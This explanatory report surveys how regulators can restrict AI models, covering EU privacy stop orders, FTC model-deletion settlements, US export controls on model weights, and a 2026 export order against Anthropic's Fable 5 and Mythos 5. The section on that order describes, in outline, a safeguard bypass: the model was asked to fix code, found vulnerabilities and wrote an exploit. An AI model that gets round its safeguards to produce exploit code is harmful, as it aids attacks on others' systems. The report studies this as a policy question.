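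The same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps. Going through these companies is probably more practical against a small undressing site with no known address, since an app store can remove an app across the EU without finding its maker.

Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. This criticism is fair for Grok on X, where the DSA already applied, but weaker for an undressing site that doesn't belong to a large platform. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the MEPs behind the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination, so he wanted to ban the technology itself.

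### What a block leaves running

Indonesia and Malaysia imposed their blocks less than two weeks after the flood of images began, and neither had to evaluate the model first. But their blocks, like China's, left the model available in other countries. Many people can also get round a national block with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from abroad.

The evidence against Grok was also unusually easy to find, because the chatbot posted its images on a public network. A model's ability to write attack code produces no such public evidence until someone uses it. If researchers showed that a short prompt made a hosted chatbot write working attack code, Ofcom would probably have no case today, since code in a private chat is neither shared content nor a search result. The Commission might have a case under the DSA, which counts harm to public security as a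 systemic risk, but only if the chatbot was part of a very large platform or search engine. The company could then satisfy the Commission by removing the chatbot from that platform, and still sell the model elsewhere.

Even where regulators got the changes they wanted from SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, those changes were to the service. The limits on pornography that the company agreed with Ofcom apply to people with UK internet addresses and do not require it to remove the model's ability to make pornographic images.

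## Data protection and consumer protection orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the popular chatbot Replika offline in February 2023 and ChatGPT eight weeks later, nearly three years before Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. It was the first regulator in a democracy to shut down a major chatbot, and it did so without relying on an AI law.

### How a privacy order stops a chatbot

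The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people. A chatbot company stores account details and whatever users type, so it can hardly serve anyone without processing personal data. Article 58 lets a national authority limit or ban that processing, temporarily or permanently. If the authority bans a company from processing the data of people in Italy, the company has to stop offering its chatbot there.

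The authority must identify a breach of the GDPR, but it does not need a court order or evidence that anyone was harmed. In urgent cases the Garante's president can act alone, but the order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within 30 days. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Italian law adds a criminal penalty. The company can appeal to an ordinary court within 30 days, or 60 if it is based abroad.

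National authorities have the most freedom against companies without an office in the EU. Once a company has a main establishment in one member state, that country's regulator takes the lead in cross-border cases. For many American technology companies, that regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Under Article 66, other regulators can still take urgent measures, but only on their own territory and for at most three months. For longer measures, they must ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit.

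### Stop orders since 2023

| Case | Main trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, February 2023 | No age checks, unsuitable replies to children | The service in Italy | 140 days until the Garante agreed to its return on conditions |
| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | No clear legal basis for training, no age checks | The service in Italy | About four weeks |
| Meta, Brazil, July 2024 | Use of people's posts to train AI | Training on Brazilian users' data | About two months |
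| Grok, Ireland, August 2024 | Use of X posts to train AI | Training on certain European users' posts | Permanent |
| DeepSeek, Italy, January 2025 | Inadequate answers and privacy policy | Processing of data from people in Italy | Still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, February 2025 | Transfers of user data abroad | New app downloads | 72 days |

Replika offers a "virtual friend" that users can set up as a mentor or romantic partner. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) cites press reports of tests in which the app gave children "utterly inappropriate replies". The Garante found that the sign-up page asked only for a name, email address and gender, and that the chatbot kept talking to users who said they were underage. It addressed this safety concern through data protection law. Because children in Italy cannot make a contract for such a service, a contract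 could not justify the use of their data.

Luka, the American company behind Replika, blocked access from Italy and twice asked for the order to be lifted. In June 2023 the Garante set six conditions, which are listed in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). They included an age gate, a waiting period to stop children from immediately trying another birth date, and a plan to let users report inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, and Luka appealed.

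The ChatGPT order followed a data breach on 20 March 2023. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) describes other concerns, including false statements about people and the lack of any age filter. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and met the Garante by video within a week.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set OpenAI nine conditions, none of which limited what the model could do. Seven were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and correct or erase false information about them. It also had to ask users their age, submit a plan by 31 May for verifying it, and run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT returned at the end of April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* notes a more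 visible privacy policy and a new form for opting out of training.

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to the two companies that operate the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive limitation" with immediate effect and set no terms for DeepSeek's return. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in, which made the companies' claim hard to believe.

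DeepSeek accepted a recommendation from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025. Existing users could keep using the app, but the Commission advised them not to enter personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Investigators found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance.

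The Commission recommended deleting those prompts, appointing a Korean representative and improving security. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that Korean law treats a company that accepts such recommendations within ten days as having received a formal correction order. Downloads resumed on 28 April, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations only in part. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) contrasts this cooperation with Italy's ban. Korea's approach produced more changes at DeepSeek than Italy's did, but it depended on the company's cooperation.

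### Orders against training

The Irish and Brazilian cases stopped the use of data for training but left the chatbots running. X had been training Grok on its European users' public posts. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the DPC alleged that X had refused to stop the training or delay the next version of Grok. The DPC therefore used an Irish law that lets it ask the High Court to halt data processing when people's rights need urgent protection. X called the requested orders "draconian" but agreed on 8 August 2024 to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August.

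On 4 September X made that undertaking permanent and the case ended (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X's lawyer told the court that the company had already deleted the data. The reported undertaking did not require X to delete or retrain any version of Grok already trained on those posts. The court never ruled on whether X had broken the law.

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and exclude the data of under-18s.

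Meta had also paused similar plans in the EU that June at the DPC's request. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that training resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, better ways to object and filters on the model's output. This is the nearest privacy regulators have come to conditioning a model before its release, and they did it by controlling one source of its training data. A developer with enough other data could still have trained a very capable model during the pause.

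### OpenAI's successful appeal

In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the decision because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante started the formal proceedings. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

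The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The judge rejected the distinction, partly because a regulator would have to classify the breach before knowing whether it had authority to investigate. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

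Under the court's reasoning, a company under investigation can change its regulator by establishing itself in another EU country before the final decision. The judgment did not concern the 2023 stop order, and the court listed urgent measures under Article 66 among the exceptions to the lead regulator's authority. In a similar emergency today, Italy could probably still stop ChatGPT, but only for three months without help from the Board. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so it could face a longer ban.

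### Can a regulator order a model deleted?

A stop order leaves the model intact. A European regulator that wanted the weights destroyed would first have to address whether they contain personal data. The DPC referred that question to the European Data Protection Board on the day the Grok case ended, and the Board answered with Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024.

The Board said a model trained on personal data is anonymous if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. It did not accept that models are automatically anonymous because their weights are only numbers. Regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

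Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on posts from a health forum. If testers can get the model to reproduce a patient's name and diagnosis, the model still contains personal data and the GDPR applies to its use. If careful testing shows that this is very unlikely, the model may be anonymous. The regulator can still fine the company for the training, but according to the Opinion, that breach should not affect the model's later operation if the operation involves no personal data.

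Under the Opinion, a regulator can order the company to erase the unlawfully processed data or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Proportionality would be a serious obstacle to deleting a frontier model, which may have cost billions to train and may serve millions of people. The company would also offer to filter the model's output or retrain it instead. Opinions of this kind are not binding law, though the Tribunale di Roma treated an earlier one as authoritative guidance.

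The Opinion also matters for open-weight models. A company that runs a downloaded copy containing personal data has its own duties under the GDPR, including checking whether the developer obtained the model lawfully. A European regulator could therefore order that company to stop using its copy, which the Commission cannot do under Article 93. However, the regulator would have to find each company, and the GDPR exempts people who use a model for purely personal purposes.

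South Korea has gone further than Europe in practice. In January 2025 its regulator found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent 40 million users' data to Alipay, which used it to build customer scores for Apple. The regulator ordered Alipay to erase the scoring model. European authorities had until then concentrated on the underlying data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Alipay's model had only one customer, so it was much easier to give up than a general model that thousands of businesses depend on would be.

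### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its nearest general power belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

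The FTC cannot simply order a product offline, as the Garante can. It has to bring an administrative case, which can take years if the company fights it, or ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle, and three settlements required them to destroy models as well as data:

- **Everalbum (2021).** This photo app misled users about when it applied face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.
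- **WW (2022).** The company formerly called Weight Watchers had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.
- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain's face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC barred the company from using such technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the models built on them.

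The Rite Aid case is the closest of the three to AI safety, because the FTC objected to the harm the system caused and to the company's failure to take reasonable precautions. A frontier developer could face a similar complaint if it ignored a known danger to consumers. It could also face a deception case if it advertised safety tests it had not carried out, though a developer that promises less about safety runs less risk of such a case.

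The FTC has also become more reluctant to hold companies responsible for what users might do with their tools. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews, but in December 2025 it set aside the settlement order as a burden on AI innovation. A claim that a chatbot is unlawful because criminals could use it to write attack code would have to overcome the same objection.

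In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC can force companies to hand over documents in such an inquiry, but they can keep releasing models unless the agency obtains an order or they agree to stop.

### Using these powers for safety

The case for using privacy law is based on its record. The Garante stopped DeepSeek two days after first writing to the company, while the European Commission has not yet announced any restriction on a model under the AI Act. Every EU country already has a privacy regulator with staff and experience of dealing with these companies. Cross-Border Data Forum counts only one final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI, the one the Rome court annulled, but argues that regulators still obtained changes to ChatGPT and to Meta's training plans.

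Some of those changes made products safer. The company behind Replika gave users a way to report harmful replies and offered to end sexual conversations in Italy. In that case the danger and the legal breach overlapped, because the people at risk were children whose data the company was using unlawfully.

Data protection and safety concerns overlap much less when the danger is a model's ability to write attack code or help someone make a weapon. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could probably find some fault in such a chatbot's privacy notice or age checks, and might have it offline in Italy the next day. The company could then fix those faults and ask for the order to be lifted. The Garante would have little legal ground to refuse, even though the model could still write attack code.

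## US export control law and model weights

US export control officials can require a licence based on what an item can do, where it is going or who will use it. They can therefore act against a company that has broken no rule, unlike a privacy regulator, which has to find something wrong with how a company handles data. Their main statute for commercial technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military or similar uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

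The licence rules apply to transfers to foreign countries and foreign people. They don't stop an American company from training a model, using it with American staff or selling access to Americans in the United States.

### Items, releases and deemed exports

An "item" can be a physical good, software or technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules apply to everything in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign items made with American parts or technology. So an American model's weights stay under the rules after a copy reaches Germany, and sending that copy to a third country is a "reexport".

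Most exports need no licence, because BIS's general rule lets a company export an item freely unless the regulations specifically require one. The main source of such requirements is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (software has a D). Each entry gives reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. Items without an entry are called "EAR99". They can go to most countries freely, but Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that they remain subject to controls on particular users and uses. For example, unlisted software can still need a licence if the buyer runs a missile programme.

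A company exports technology when it sends that technology out of the United States, including over the internet. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

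A release has to reveal the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list as entry 4E091. This was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip sales around the world. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). BIS believed that no model had yet reached that threshold but expected the leading ones to do so soon. China's 2026 draft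 export controls use the same threshold.

Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would normally have refused one for countries outside a list of close partners. The control would also have covered weights trained abroad on certain chips under US jurisdiction, so a developer couldn't have avoided it by moving the training run abroad.

Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with less compute than the most powerful published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. A private version of a published model was also exempt if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. Licensing a model achieves little when foreign buyers can download a better one. But the exemption for closed models also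 meant that whichever laboratory published the largest model, possibly a Chinese one, would set the threshold for American export controls.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The Commerce Department said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" (Star Tribune, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*).

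Many accounts date the rescission of the Diffusion Rule to May 2025, but BIS did not formally rescind it until 18 months later. In June 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still described 4E091 as a requirement that BIS was not enforcing. The formal rescission was part of a new rule on chips and data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

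No list entry for model weights therefore appears to be in force in December 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists new controls on chips, data centres and chip makers, none of which replaces 4E091.

### Temporary listings and private letters

BIS could quickly reimpose export controls on model weights because the Act exempts its decisions from most of the procedures federal agencies normally follow, including notice and public comment before a new rule. Congress requires a comment period when the government formally identifies an "emerging" technology for control, but BIS has two ways to act sooner.

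BIS can temporarily list an item in the 0Y521 series, where Y stands for a letter that depends on the type of item. The listing can take effect as soon as BIS publishes it and normally lasts a year, though it can be extended. In January 2020, BIS used this method for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Developers could then check whether their models met the published description.

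The other is an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement applies at once, even if the item is not on the list. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June 2026. BIS usually bases a letter on the risk that the item will reach a forbidden user or be put to a forbidden use. The Act also allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

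Formally, both tools require a licence rather than ban exports. BIS can refuse the licence or grant it for certain customers only, so it can use the same power to block a release or put conditions on it. A company that exports without a required licence faces a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Act bars companies from using the usual statute for challenging federal agencies in court, which leaves them with narrower arguments, such as that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

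A letter is faster than a listing and can stay secret, but a competitor with an equally capable model may receive no letter.

### Weights on a foreign server or a foreign engineer's screen

An American developer that copies its closed weights to a data centre in London is exporting them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control, since they are the technology itself. However, the regulations do not treat storing a properly encrypted copy in most foreign countries as an export. But if transferring the weights requires a licence, so does sending someone the password when the developer knows that this would release the weights.

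With no list entry in force, the developer in this example needs a licence only if the user or use is restricted, the weights are being copied to an embargoed country, or BIS has sent the developer a letter.

If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens the weights in San Francisco, this is probably a deemed export to Canada, even though the files stay there. If BIS required a licence for every country, the company would need one before she could continue her work, even if she had helped train the model. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The Diffusion Rule had an exception for some permanent employees.

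The company might argue that weights resemble object code, since computers run them and people can't read them. If a court agreed, the deemed-export rule would not apply to the engineer. BIS avoided this argument in 2025 by listing weights as technology rather than software, but the question would be open again if BIS issued a letter without a list entry.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

When a user in Paris queries a model hosted in Virginia, only text crosses the border. For most of the past two decades, BIS would have said that this is not an export.

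BIS set out its position on cloud computing in three advisory opinions. In 2009 it concluded that renting out computing power fell outside the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In 2011 it advised that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who maintain their servers, because the customer, not the cloud company, is the exporter of the customer's data. In 2014 it applied similar reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading. According to Mayer Brown, all three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026 and companies widely rely on them.

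BIS could argue that frontier models are different because access to them can gradually transfer some of their capability. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but that this possibility has never made sharing object code a deemed export.

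A better argument is that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled exports. The control list covers technology used to develop "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build such software, the explanation may count as controlled technology, and it plainly crosses the border. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But it would justify controlling only those answers. To block all foreign access on this ground, the government would have to show that the company's filters can't reliably stop them.

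BIS has already moved away from its 2009 opinion on chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The requirement can also apply when a data centre uses the chips to train or supply models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

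A developer that serves Chinese companies from a large data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a licence because of the chips its model runs on. It would not need one for those chips if it served the same companies from Virginia, because the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, as *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out.

### The Remote Access Security Act

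Congress has considered giving BIS an explicit power over remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. If the Commerce Secretary determined that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, BIS could require licences for it and punish violations. BIS would have to keep congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

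The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence package, but the Act is not among the three named in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

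Opponents of a broad reading of the current law cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power, and WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had advocated for it. The argument is fair but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, states only that the existing Act does not "explicitly" address remote access.

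### When publication ends the control

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes unclassified technology and software made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Once a developer has published its weights in this way, nobody needs a BIS licence to send them abroad. Sanctions law and a separate ban on Americans helping foreign weapons programmes can still apply.

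Some developers let people download weights only after accepting terms that limit redistribution, and BIS could argue that those weights are not "published". The exclusion for published material also covers only what the developer has released, so if the developer later improves the model and keeps the new version private, the new weights are subject to the regulations.

The exclusion is a BIS rule, so BIS could amend it. It already has two exceptions, which keep controls on some published encryption software and on files posted online that are ready for a machine to produce a firearm. BIS could add a third for the weights of models above some level of compute or tested capability. Developers would then need a licence before publishing those weights online. They would probably object first that the licence requirement violates the free speech guarantee in the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

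### Are weights protected speech?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States required licences to export strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express their ideas, and objected that officials had nearly unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review. *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the court withdrew the ruling when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before that hearing took place.

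Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government would let him export a printed book containing the code but not the same code in electronic form, a distinction that remains in the regulations. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that the government may regulate what code does under a less demanding test. The restriction must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

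The gun cases were less favourable to publishers. In 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted files for a 3D-printed pistol, and the State Department told it to remove them. An appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the restriction while the lawsuit continued, without deciding whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that the company would suffer only a delay if it later won, whereas files released during the case would stay online forever. A judge could apply the same reasoning to model weights.

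Developers who publish weights can argue that they are communicating with other researchers. People study published weights to learn how models work, and they also change the weights and publish the results, much as programmers do with source code. A licence requirement would stop this exchange before publication, and American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. A rule based only on training compute would also cover models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

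The government would reply that nobody reads model weights. A training process produces them for a machine to run, whereas people write source code partly for other people to read. The *Bernstein* majority limited its ruling to source code and left object code undecided. Officials could also say that they object to what the model can do, not to any idea its developer wants to express. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although that case involved a special statute on nuclear secrets, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

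No court has yet ruled on model weights. A court would probably give their publication some First Amendment protection, because so much research depends on it, and then apply the less demanding test from *Junger*. A narrow rule would have a reasonable chance of passing that test if it covered only models that had shown a specific, severe capability and gave developers a quick decision and access to a judge. A secret letter with no stated criteria would have most of the faults that the judges found in *Bernstein*.

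### Similar controls in the EU and the UK

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 and the UK's export rules also apply when someone sends software or technology abroad electronically. Neither control list appears to have an entry for model weights, and both generally exclude software and technology in the public domain.

Authorities in the EU can still require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or, in an arms-embargoed country, for certain military uses. This works much like the American letter, but national authorities make the decision, not the Commission. EU countries can also add their own controls for reasons of public security.

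Britain's Export Control Act 2002 explicitly protects publication. Under section 8, ministers may not use an export control order to stop someone from making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than needed. A British developer could rely on this if a court accepted that model weights are information.

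## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

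### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on Tuesday 9 June, with much stronger safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before launch the company spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside organisations. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that unnamed people told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had approved Fable's launch.

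Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic confirms that the order came after officials learned of the researchers' report. Only unnamed sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with officials on Friday 12 June.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that day, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence for any export of the two models, including deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

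The widely repeated claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply comes from one unnamed person close to the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions no deadline and says only that the order took effect immediately.

### Why Americans lost access too

Under the order, Anthropic could have kept serving American citizens and permanent residents, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A student on a visa may have an American internet address and payment card, so neither proves citizenship. Business accounts are harder still to check, since a company in Ohio may have engineers in Toronto.

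At about $300,000 per violation, Anthropic could have faced $300 million in penalties if it had mistakenly given 1,000 foreign users access. The company disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models running. Its foreign employees also lost access to the two models.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. She pointed out that it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. The European Commission, for example, had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models.

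### How serious was the flaw?

Rozenshtein summarises the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards, and that it could help make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The company refused, and Commerce imposed the controls as a last resort. On this account, the global shutdown gave officials roughly what they had originally asked for. Neither Anthropic's statement of 12 June nor its longer post of 30 June mentions such a request.

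Anthropic describes a much smaller problem. On 12 June it said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In its later post, it added that Fable had also written code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit.

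Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a lot to lose. They also don't fully address the government's concern, because they measured only what the bypass had produced. Officials could reasonably worry about what else the safeguards were blocking. Fable runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. If one bypass worked, another might expose far more of that ability.

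The problem is that this argument applies to every developer, because nobody has made safeguards that can't be bypassed. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new frontier releases. The government reportedly had no plans to apply that standard to other models with similar cyber capabilities.

That led some people to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic after designating it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the export order to that dispute. The administration said the two were unrelated, and no public evidence settles the question.

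### The terms of the return

Anthropic flew a technical team to Washington that weekend. After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. Under it, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff. More than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions could use the model again.

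Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model, since they could vet 100 institutions but not the general public. According to Semafor, they had also been concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecoms company.

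Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to 9to5Mac, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report any malicious activity it found.

Anthropic had also worked with the government on a new filter. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before, which then go to an older model. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, found both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the department's order, extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, and Anthropic is the only public source here for CAISI's opinion.

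Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 from 1 July. Anthropic promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

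After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners would get Mythos 5, so access remained subject to an informal condition.

### Is a hosted model an item?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries. Both apply only if the models are items under export control law and Anthropic was exporting them.

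The government has a fairly good argument that they are items. The Biden administration treated model weights as technology, and weights stored on a server are still technology. But Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated the model itself as the controlled item. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so nobody had this kind of model in mind. The definition also requires a link to some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify one.

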